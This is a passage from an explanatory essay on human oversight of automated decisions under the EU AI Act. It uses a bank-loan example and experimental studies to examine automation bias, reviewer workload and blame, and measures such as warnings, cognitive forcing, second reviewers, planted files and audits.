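The EDPS also mentions that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and a display that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. All of these affect an adviser's ability to recognise an error, while a manager's prohibition on overriding affects whether he corrects it. The number of changed categories doesn't show which problem was present, because an adviser who has no time to look and one who isn't allowed to act both leave the category as it is. If the service had lifted the prohibition and done nothing else,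 overworked advisers might still have changed very few categories.

According to the EDPS, targets had a large role in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where internal policies and performance targets put the number of debt notices sent to welfare recipients ahead of their accuracy. The EDPS presents this as a case of employees who had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but whose intentions did not match their role. That description attributes the problem to the employees' intentions, although by the EDPS's own account the targets caused it.

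The EDPS says that notices often went out without adequate oversight and that many employees processed them without proper review. These could be different failures. Targets can discourage employees from checking the notices they handle, but they can't have that effect when no employee sees the notice. The EDPS does not say how many notices employees handled, so it is unclear from its account how much of the harm came from targets and how much from the absence of a reviewer.

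In the best experimental evidence on incentives, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. So what reviewers are held accountable for can change how they review. A speed target could reasonably be expected to do harm, but the evidence for that comes mainly from cases such as Robodebt, where many things went wrong at once.

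### From a takeover to a wrong refusal

A single change can affect the AI's performance and the reviewer's ability and willingness to correct it. Suppose the bank takes over a smaller lender whose customers are mostly self-employed. The share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 40%, and each credit officer gets 120 files a day instead of 40. Managers, under pressure to make the takeover profitable, start listing every override that ends in default.

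A carpenter from the smaller lender applies for a loan. Her tax returns show that she earns most of her money in summer every year. The model learned mainly from people with monthly salaries, so it treats her low winter income as a sign of trouble and recommends refusing her. The officer, who has four minutes, glances at the returns and suspects that the recommendation is wrong, but he would need longer to be sure. He remembers the manager's list and confirms the refusal.

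The carpenter receives a letter saying she doesn't meet the bank's criteria. She assumes someone has checked her case, and borrows elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank never learns that she would have repaid, so its records don't show a mistake.

| Link in the chain | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| New customers or surroundings make the AI less accurate | Case and field studies, including the 2016 Tesla crash and the clinics that Beede and colleagues studied |
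| More files mean that the officer checks less | Partial experimental support: people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work. The effect of daily volume rests on cases such as Poland |
| An officer who is used to the system looks less carefully | Experiments with flight simulators and medical images. Evidence of lasting skill loss is conflicting |
| Fear of blame stops him from acting on his doubt | Case studies in Poland and Australia. An experiment shows that accountability affects errors, but not that blame suppresses justified overrides |
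| Nobody discovers the wrong refusal | No experiment needed: a bank can't observe whether someone repays a loan it never made |

The evidence supports the links separately, but no study has followed the whole chain from a change at a bank to a refusal like the carpenter's.

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how the changes combine. Before the takeover, the system is wrong on 5.1% of files. The officer recognises 50% of its errors and overrides 80% of those, so about 31 errors per 1,000 files get past him. After the takeover, the system is wrong on 8.4% of files and he recognises 20% of the errors. If the manager's list halves his willingness to 40%, about 77 errors get past him. The system makes 65% more errors than before, but the number that nobody corrects has grown about two and a half times. (These figures leave out right recommendations that he wrongly overrides.)

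| What the bank restores after the takeover | Errors that get past the officer, per 1,000 files |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77 |
| His willingness, by dropping the list | 71 |
| His time, by returning to 40 files a day | 67 |
| Both | 50 |

Restoring only the reviewer's willingness to correct errors prevents about 7 of them, and restoring only his time prevents about 10. Restoring both prevents about 27, because the extra time lets him find errors that he is willing to correct. Even then, more errors go uncorrected than before the takeover, because the model is still less accurate for customers like the carpenter.

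## The argument for examining context when oversight is designed

In the takeover example, nobody changed the loan model or replaced the credit officer, yet far more wrong recommendations got past him. Someone who had designed the bank's oversight by studying only the model and the officer would not have seen this coming. The argument for examining context generalises from cases like this:

1. How well an AI system and its reviewer perform depends on outside conditions, such as who applies, how many files arrive, and what happens to an officer whose override turns out badly.
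2. These conditions differ between organisations that use the same system, and they change over time.
3. Tests of the system alone do not reveal them.
4. A reviewer cannot repair the conditions that disable his own review.
5. Whoever designs the oversight must therefore examine the conditions before use, and again during it.

The evidence that conditions matter is uneven, as the cases from clinics, job centres and roads showed, but the argument depends only on some of them mattering a great deal. It is hard to dispute that conditions differ and change. For example, a village savings bank and an online lender may buy the same model and use it under different conditions.

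Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of every 1,000 files at both lenders. The savings bank's officers recognise half the errors and act on 80% of those, so 30 errors get past them. The online lender's officers are rushed and afraid of blame. They recognise 20% of the errors and act on 40% of those, so 46 get past them. The provider's test correctly gives a 5% error rate for both lenders, but it doesn't measure this difference in review. The provider could also test the model together with some officers, but that would measure review under the provider's own conditions.

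The claim about reviewers is a little too strong. An officer can complain about his workload, and sometimes his manager will listen. But he can't lower the quota himself, and with four minutes per file, he may not know what he is missing.

The argument also has a gap, because examining conditions helps only if someone then changes them or stops relying on the review. If a bank studies its officers' workload but leaves it at 120 files a day, their review is no more reliable than before. The conclusion is best read as requiring any organisation that presents human review as a safeguard to find out whether its conditions allow that review to work, and to act on what it finds.

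### Which conditions to examine

One objection is that context has no boundary. Interest rates, the office heating, the officer's commute and a newspaper story about loan fraud could all affect a decision. Nobody can examine everything, and a bank that tried might overlook the serious problems because of all the paperwork.

A rule can limit the task. A condition deserves examination if:

- it could plausibly change the system's accuracy, the reviewer's ability to recognise errors, or his willingness to override;
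- the effect could be large enough to change a decision about the oversight, such as how many officers to employ or whether to rely on them at all;
- the provider or the deployer can change the condition or respond to it.

At the savings bank, tripling the number of files might cut the share of errors that officers recognise from 50% to 20%, so that 42 errors per 1,000 files would get past them instead of 30. A less readable typeface might cut the share only to 48%, letting through fewer than one extra error per 1,000 files. If each error costs the bank and the customer a combined €1,000, the extra files would cost €12,000 per 1,000 decisions and the typeface €800. These figures are rough guesses, but they are enough to decide what to study first. A recession also meets the rule because, although the bank can't prevent one, it can retest the model when one begins.

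The rule will miss conditions that nobody has thought of, so the bank also needs a check that doesn't depend on its list, such as blindly re-examining a random sample of files. If errors rise while every listed condition stays the same, the list is incomplete. The bank should also repeat its examination of conditions at fixed intervals and after any change that could affect the answers, such as a new model version, a new sales target or a takeover.

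### Who answers for a wrong refusal

Examining context could also spread responsibility so widely that nobody holds it. If the carpenter complained about being refused, the officer could blame the quota, his manager could blame the takeover, and the provider could blame the bank's unusual customers. Each would be partly right. If the officer alone were responsible, the carpenter would at least know whom to hold to account.

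Gaube and colleagues came across this problem when they documented oversight for an imagined hiring system. Writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed an existing risk that responsibility would be spread unclearly between two people who were both formally in charge of oversight. This gave them a reason to define the roles more clearly.

Leaving context out would also put responsibility in the wrong place. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that the AI Act's lack of proper organisational oversight risks placing a disproportionate burden on the appointed reviewers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". A bank can avoid this by making each condition the responsibility of someone with the power to change it. The head of lending would answer for the quota, and the risk team for retesting the model.

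Giving each condition its own owner is not quite enough, because the conditions interact. After the takeover, restoring both the officer's time and his willingness to override prevented more errors than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone, so neither owner could tell which errors he was responsible for. One executive therefore has to have authority over both conditions and answer for the total number of errors.

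### When good conditions are not enough

Outside conditions are worth studying even if bias persists when they are good, because improving them can still reduce it. Corrêa and colleagues also point out that reviewers with training, authority and time may still be poor at detecting errors. The puzzle experiments give this concern some support, since people who received payment and feedback still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. But these outside conditions roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected those answers.

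The argument is only that bad conditions can make a capable reviewer ineffective. Even under good conditions, the reviewer may not be good enough. The people examining the conditions must therefore be free to conclude that the bank should not rely on review, and that it has to improve the model, use it for fewer customers, or do without it. If they can only recommend more support for the reviewer, they are assuming that review works, which the examination was supposed to test.

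### What a provider cannot know

A software company that sells its loan model to forty banks cannot know the workload at each one. Yet Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the context of use, and the provider has to identify those measures before any bank starts using the system. Corrêa and colleagues object that the Act gives most of the decisions about oversight measures to the party that knows least about the setting. The Act does not oblige the provider and deployer to cooperate before first use. The provider must monitor its product after sale and can learn from the banks then, but by that time the banks may already have wrongly refused loans to customers.

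Design choices can also limit what a bank can do. If the provider's screen always shows the score first, the bank can't ask its officers to judge the file before seeing the score. Corrêa and colleagues want providers and deployers to talk before first use, and want interfaces that deployers can adjust.

The objection is a reason not to place the duty on the provider alone, but it doesn't undermine the case for examining context. The provider can state the conditions under which it tested the system, for instance that officers had ten minutes per file and that one applicant in ten was self-employed. The bank can then compare these with its own conditions. Sometimes one organisation holds both roles. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. A bank that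 set up an ordinary chatbot to assess borrowers could therefore be the provider too, and it should already know its own workload.

### The duty to enable awareness

The mismatch between duty and control is especially clear for automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse the Act's requirement that providers enable reviewers to remain aware of this bias. To their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and the drafting history barely explains why lawmakers chose this one.

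Research links the bias to the interface, the information it presents, tiredness, training, accountability, workload, task complexity and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the bank controls or influences most of the other factors. Article 14 nevertheless addresses the provider, because EU product-safety law focuses on whoever supplies the product.

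Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notification, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. On their stricter reading, the measures have to work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Deployers also share the duty wherever they control the causes, because Article 26 requires them to assign competent, trained and supported people. They present this extension to deployers as plausible, and a court might not accept it. Even on their reading, the word "awareness" is a poor fit, because a lower quota could reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

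A provider eager to comply might also design the system to cast so much doubt on its own output that officers override it too often. The extra mistakes would harm the bank and its customers.

Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator could treat biased decisions as evidence that a provider had failed, but one decision rarely proves bias, and re-enacting a review process as an experiment is expensive. The right answer may be in dispute too. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men get interviews, the ratio is 75% and the system fails. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has so far relied less on such statistics. (With groups this small, inviting one more woman would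 raise the ratio to 100%.)

For now, they conclude, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias. An expert could look at the time stamps in the bank's log, for example. A confirmation after four seconds would show that Ben had not read the file, but one after half an hour would show little about Anna, who read the letter and may still have been swayed. Outside conditions are much easier to prove than either officer's state of mind, because the bank has records of files per day and of any list of failed overrides. A regulator could use these records to establish, for example, that an officer had four minutes per file.

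Complying with these duties would not settle whether the bank complies with the GDPR. In SCHUFA, the Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, not just at who formally made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and the deployer have both met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

### What fairness requires of the setting

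Corrêa and colleagues identify three ways in which human oversight is supposed to make decisions fairer. A reviewer may prevent discrimination, give the customer someone to hold accountable, and respond with empathy to circumstances the system ignores. Each depends on the setting. To notice discrimination, the officer needs to know which groups the bank serves. He can fairly answer for a decision only if the bank gave him real control over it. He can't consider the carpenter's seasonal income if he has no time to read her tax returns.

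They argue that the Act only partly supports these aims, because it says little about how deployers should organise the work and contains no explicit safeguard on time. It could have required deployers to allow enough time for the system in question without setting a number of minutes. One could read the "necessary support" in Article 26 as including time, but a bank could contest that reading more easily than an explicit rule.

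Empathy can also conflict with equal treatment, as when an officer looks for extenuating circumstances only for customers he likes. Giving the officer more time would not prevent that, so the bank would still have to compare how he treats similar customers.

### The draft standard and the missing guidance

A European standard may answer some of these questions. Once the EU publishes one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. The work is late, and in October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offered national advice in the meantime. The December 2025 revision of its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) still referred to a planned standard that would cover logging, transparency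 and oversight together.

By August 2026 oversight had a draft of its own, prEN 18229-3. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from the German standards institute, lists clauses on:

- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it;
- overload and conflict;
- review of oversight assignments;
- oversight measures that the deployer carries out.

DIN set 7 October 2026 as the end of the German public enquiry, so the text may still change.

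The clause on testing goes beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier had suggested that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubted that lawmakers or standards bodies would want to prescribe it for every high-risk system. They also proposed that standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements would develop with the evidence and cover other biases too.

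The draft will not close the gap between provider and deployer by itself. It is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from BSI, the British standards body. Those organisations are mostly providers, which can specify what a bank should do but have no authority over its managers.

Official guidance is less advanced. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and they leave the requirements for such systems and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft does state that involving a human does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

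Laux and Ruschemeier point to a loophole in the Act. Providers may decide for themselves that certain systems on the high-risk list pose no significant risk, for instance because the system is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias can give such a system more influence than its provider intended, yet the oversight duties would not apply to it.

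### Two layers and a template

Gaube and colleagues' framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, offers a way to examine the setting without depending on the standard. It separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, the people involved and the organisation around them. The oversight layer is the supervision of all this, and has its own task, technology, personnel and organisation. It divides into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, and at each level people monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene.

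The layers describe roles, so one person can appear in both. The credit officer belongs to the task layer when he decides on a loan and to real-time oversight when he checks the recommendation. People at one level can also pass a problem to another. If he notices that the model keeps misreading tax returns, he can override each recommendation, but he needs the risk team to get the model fixed.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template. The first table fills in the task layer for the bank after the takeover.

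| Task layer | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide who gets a loan. The risks are bad loans, wrongful refusals and discrimination |
| AI system | Recommends granting or refusing. Its known weakness is irregular income |
| People | Credit officers, who may override, and the customers who apply |
| Organisation | Managers assign 120 files per officer per day and list every override that ends in default |

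The second table sets out the oversight the bank might plan.

| Oversight layer | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Stop a wrong decision before the letter goes out | Detect errors that build up across many files | Check that the bank meets its legal duties |
| Technology | A warning on files with irregular income | Monthly error figures by customer group | Audit log and complaints register |
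| Personnel | Credit officer, with a senior colleague for doubtful files | Risk team | Compliance officer |
| Organisation | Ten minutes per file, no penalty for a reasoned override | Authority to change the quota or suspend the model | Reports to the board, not to lending managers |
| Monitor | Compare the file with the recommendation | Re-examine random samples, track applicants and workload | Review training, complaints and refusals by group |
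| Assess risk | Has the system missed or misread a fact? | Have errors increased for any group? | Could this pattern be unlawful? |
| Decide | Override if the evidence is strong enough | Apply limits set in advance | Take legal advice and record the reasons |
| Intervene | Change the decision and report the fault | Retrain the model, cut the quota or exclude some files | Order a correction, inform the provider and authorities |

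The two tables contradict each other. At ten minutes each, 120 files take 20 hours. The managers' list is also a penalty for overriding, or at least feels like one. The bank could have found both conflicts on paper before the carpenter applied. The tables also show who would have to resolve the conflicts. In this framework, systemic oversight can change both the model and how the task is organised, so the risk team needs authority over the quota. Many banks would probably give it access only to the model's error figures.

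Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it prompted structured reflection and brought out risks that people might otherwise have overlooked. Co-authors with expertise in each field filled it in, and the exercise did not measure whether completing the template reduces errors. Under the instructions, users may also leave out layers and treat the listed points as examples. This keeps the work manageable, but a bank could omit the quota altogether, even though that would go against the rule for choosing conditions.

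### The person judged

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system. Ji asks whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it.

Ji does not discuss this framework, but the criticism fits the framework's hiring example. The template has a place for the people who use the system or are affected by it, but the example describes only the hiring manager. The applicants supply the videos that the system scores and might suffer discrimination, but they have no part in the monitoring. The framework does allow affected people to have a role. Gaube and colleagues mention a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require that a model be retrained.

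The bank's complaints register serves a similar purpose, but the carpenter never complained, because she assumed someone had checked her case. A complaints register will miss customers who are reassured by the promise of human review. If the bank's letter had told her that her income was too low from November to February, she could have replied that she earns most of her money in summer. The bank would also have learned about a kind of error that it can't detect from its repayment data. People who write back may not be typical of those the bank refuses, so it would still need random checks.

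Ji thinks that even a good right of reply can start too late. Researchers use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to get a different decision by changing something within her control. The bank might tell the carpenter that she would qualify with a steady monthly income. She could get one by giving up her business for a salaried job, but she may want to dispute whether steady income is a fair test of who repays. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a life, such as a career. Most loans are not like that, but this one might be if it decides whether she can stay self-employed. A credit officer with plenty of time and full authority over her file could grant her the loan, but he could not change the test for the next carpenter. To change it, the bank would have to hear from customers like her when it chooses what its model should measure.

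## Measures against biased or ineffective review, and how they have performed

The bank now knows how its loan desk failed the carpenter and has to decide what to change. It can try to improve its officers' judgment, reorganise their work, or reconsider whether to use the system and the review. Review helps only if officers correct more errors than they add, so more overrides are not necessarily better. A test of any measure should therefore examine how officers perform when the system is right as well as when it is wrong.

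### Warnings and training

A simple remedy for undue trust is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with an invented medical task. Participants classified 60 tissue samples by the colour of their cells, helped by an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, and then classified 25 more alone. In the first experiment, some of the 175 participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some read nothing about its accuracy. Those told how often the AI was wrong followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those told how often it was right, and repeated fewer of its mistakes when working alone.

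A general warning about errors and bias also helped in the second experiment. In the third, however, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked without it, even when they had read the warning. This comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because people could do the task well without help and had little to gain from it.

The bank may as well change "95% accurate" to "wrong on 5 files in 100", since the change costs nothing, but it shouldn't expect much effect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers and recruiters who read that their AI might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as others followed a fair AI. A warning may also make officers suspicious of sound recommendations.

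The EDPS recommends that training include cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, also recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. The bank could give officers twenty old files, five of them with wrong recommendations, and then show them which document in each of the five should have raised their doubts. One of the five should have a seasonal income like the carpenter's.

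Vicente and Matute note that people who see an AI fail early follow it less, but may then become too reluctant to use it. Encountering bad advice may also teach people little. A researcher's opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Practice in judging files without a score might also help by giving officers better grounds for trusting themselves. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, people who trust automation more than their own judgment are more likely to go along with it. Such practice also maintains the skill officers need when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI agents preserve such skills, rotate supervisors and teach them to recognise their own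 fatigue. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they keep supervisors effective over months or years.

The EDPS adds that when a decision has no clear right answer, training should give reviewers criteria for a good decision. For the loan desk, this could mean a written rule on how to treat parental benefits or seasonal earnings, which would make it harder for an officer to make allowances only for customers he likes. But training takes staff time, and the bank would have to repeat it whenever a new version of the model fails in new ways.

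### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help the officer see why the system made its recommendation and judge whether the reasons are sound. The evidence on whether it does is contradictory. The 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants made worse decisions when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. The EDPS also cites a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations increased overreliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), found that explanations can also reduce it.

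The effort of checking may account for much of the difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarizes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Suppose the loan system attributes a refusal to an unpaid debt of €4,000 at a named lender. Ben can look for a letter from that lender in a minute. If the explanation is instead that "payment history" lowered the score by 12 points, he would have to reassess the whole file to check this, so he will probably take it on trust.

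An explanation can therefore be easy to understand but hard to check. This may be why the simple explanations given to clinicians did not protect them, although that experiment did not compare how much effort checking took.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies that fit this account. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations were meant to make people think for themselves. They reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check a route or a spelling mistake once it has been pointed out, whereas a prediction of default gives the officer much less to check.

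On average, explanations seem to have little effect. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, cited by Vicente and Matute, found that they made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations also don't reliably expose bias. The sepsis review describes a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not fully correct this. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, even visible grades for gender and nationality did not put people off the biased AI.

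The bank could also replace its model with one simple enough to read, such as a short set of rules. The EDPS sees a clear advantage in this for credit scoring, where a reviewer often has no obvious way to judge the result independently. If the rule were to refuse anyone with three months of low income, the officer could at least see why it does not suit the carpenter. But if the simpler model predicts default less well, the bank will make more mistakes on files where nobody overrides it. The bank should compare the two models both on their own and with officers using them.

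### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If Anna reads a file before she sees a recommendation to refuse, the recommendation can't influence how she reads it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar forms of cognitive forcing, such as a wait before the AI's suggestion appears. They analysed results from 199 people recruited online, who were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

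| Condition | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanations | 56% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who copied a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but it didn't improve overall accuracy compared with explanations. The averages imply that when the AI was correct, people were right about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a system that is wrong on 5% of files, forcing would add almost 4 mistakes per 100 files. The calculation is rough and the 5-point loss could be due to chance, but it shows how a measure that helps people resist wrong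 advice can still make their decisions worse overall.

Professionals showed a similar trade-off. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results at once, while eight made their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's results. On the findings that radiologists tend to agree about, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who judged first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first, 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone.

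The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. They changed 70 of 10,560, which was about 5% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI. If credit officers kept to their first answers as often, they would mostly ignore the system the bank was paying for.

The most recent result is more encouraging. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to judge before seeing the AI's recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in twelve classroom situations. Half the recommendations were misleading, a much higher share than a bank would accept. With misleading advice, the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right were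 1.91 times as high for those who judged first as for those who saw the recommendation first. For example, if the recommendation-first group got both right 40% of the time, the judge-first group would do so about 56% of the time. With correct advice, the odds were 0.82 times as high for those who judged first (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). That difference is not significant, but the interval is compatible with a substantial loss, for instance from 70% to 58%, and Yan says the study was not designed to rule one out.

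In other tests, such measures did not help. The physicians who classified heart sounds did no better when they judged first. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. In the meal experiment, such people benefited when they only had to find the ingredient, so personality alone does not determine who will be helped.

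The procedure also has drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, reports that people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. Officers with four minutes per file could only write down a guess before looking at the score. The procedure could also harm Mr Rossi, because a prejudiced officer would commit himself to "refuse" before seeing a fair system's score, and might then defend his answer even if the score contradicted it.

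The bank still has a good reason to use the procedure on some files, because it records what officers would have decided alone.

### A second reviewer

Under what the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls the four-eyes principle, two people review a case, so one may notice evidence that the other missed. The EDPS describes two versions. In the sequential version, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In the parallel version, both judge the case without knowing what the other thinks, so neither can sway the other. Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires separate checks for remote biometric identification.

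Suppose two officers review each recommendation, and each catches 40% of the system's errors. If their successes were independent, together they would catch 64%, since both would miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. But they read the same file and see the same recommendation, so they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are well hidden. If each officer catches 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones, each still catches 40% overall. Together they catch only 55%, even if their successes are independent within each half.

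The bank also has to decide what happens when they disagree. The table assumes that the system gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong and that the officers' mistaken overrides are independent.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| Two, either can override, independent successes | 64 | 36 | 72 |
| Two, either can override, shared blind spots | 55 | 36 | 81 |
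| Two, both must agree to override, shared blind spots | 25 | fewer than 1 | 75 |

When two officers share blind spots, letting the second override on his own gives slightly worse results than having only one officer. Requiring both to agree works better in this case, but it leaves three quarters of the system's errors uncorrected. The bank could instead send disagreements to a third person with time to investigate.

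In the veterinary experiment, Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with one another most when they saw the AI's results from the start, which suggests that seeing the same AI output makes reviewers' judgments more alike. Two officers who both start from the score are therefore less independent than they appear, even if they never speak. Ideally, one of them should read the file without the score. None of this has had a proper trial on loan files. At ten minutes each, a second reading of 1,000 files would take another 167 hours; limiting it to refusals and overrides would take less time.

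### Planted files

People stop looking carefully when they almost never find anything. Airports try to prevent this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable times and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they found them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the idea for other kinds of oversight but reports no trial results.

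If an officer meets only one real error every five weeks, two planted files a week would give him ten more errors to find in that time and add about 20 minutes of work a week. The bank could also use the planted files to measure how well he reviews. If he caught 40 of 100 planted errors in a year, it could estimate his detection rate at between 30% and 50%.

That estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones, which the officer can catch by checking a document in the file. The planted errors might also make him too suspicious of correct recommendations, so the bank should plant some of those too and count how many he overrides.

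Planted files could also reveal prejudice. The bank could submit the same finances for review twice, weeks apart, once under the name Weber and once under the name Rossi. One pair would prove little, but a consistent difference over hundreds of pairs would be hard to explain without prejudice. Staff may resent being tested, and the bank should at least tell them beforehand that it plants files.

### Samples and audits

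Re-examining a sample of past decisions takes much less work than reviewing every file twice. But the EDPS points out that the decisions have already taken effect, and people whose files are not in the sample get no protection. If the bank re-examines one refusal in twenty, the carpenter's refusal has a 5% chance of being re-examined, and by then she may already have borrowed elsewhere.

Small random samples can also miss problems that affect few customers. Suppose 40 of the bank's 1,000 refusals concern people with seasonal incomes, and half of those 40 are wrong. A random sample of 50 refusals would include about two of these customers, and would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of the 20 wrong refusals. If the bank instead re-examined 20 of the 40 seasonal-income refusals, it would expect to find ten wrong ones, though it would have to correct for this oversampling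 when estimating its overall error rate. The EDPS recommends this kind of closer scrutiny for high-risk or uncertain cases.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, another medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. These records let auditors count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often the AI helped. Auditors should break down the results by the reviewer's experience and the setting.

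The same review describes a test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI tool. The accuracy of their biopsy recommendations was 69.8% before they saw the tool's output and 69.2% after. The tool itself was right for between 40% and 100% of the patients, depending on who held the scanner. With five patients, that means two to five right answers, so the exact range means little. This variation is still a good reason for the bank to audit payslips as its branches scan them, rather than a tidy set chosen by the provider.

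Audits can find prejudice that no single file reveals. Green wants agencies to track overrides, check them for racial disparities, and keep monitoring them because people's use of an algorithm can change over time. A disparity would not prove prejudice, since the groups may differ in other ways, but it would help auditors decide where to look.

### Protected time and safe overrides

Protected time reduces the workload directly, but it is expensive. If the bank handles 1,200 files a day, cutting each officer's load from 120 to 40 means employing 30 officers instead of 10. A bank that bought the system to save money will want to know what benefit the extra 20 officers bring.

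*Stuck on Suggestions* finds the evidence on time pressure and automation bias inconclusive and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. The case for more time is stronger where the officer does not even have time to open the documents he is supposed to check. More time would not help an officer who has no way of verifying the score.

The right to override without penalty, which the EDPS considers essential, is meant to remove the fear of blame. Taken literally, it could lead to too many overrides. The officer for whom blame matters four times as much as sparing a customer overrides only when he is more than 80% sure that the system is wrong. If he faced no blame at all, he would have no personal reason not to override at the slightest doubt.

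It would be better to hold the loan officer accountable for both wrong confirmations and wrong overrides. The flight-simulator results on accountability support this general idea. If the bank always discovered a wrongful refusal and blamed him as much for it as for a default, he would override when he was more than 44% sure the refusal was wrong. But if the bank re-examines only one refusal in twenty, his threshold falls only to about 77%. Until the bank can find more of its wrongful refusals, it should judge officers on whether they had good reasons for their decisions and stop keeping lists of failed overrides. Nobody has tested how much this would help.

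### Justification before use

None of these measures determines whether the organisation should have adopted the system. Green wants government agencies to decide this in two stages, before human review begins.

In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. It must rule out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was, then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm must be rigorously tested for accuracy and fairness, and its code, training data and development must be open to inspection. The more harm a mistake would do, the stronger the evidence has to be.

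| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is less trustworthy** | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| **Algorithm is more trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

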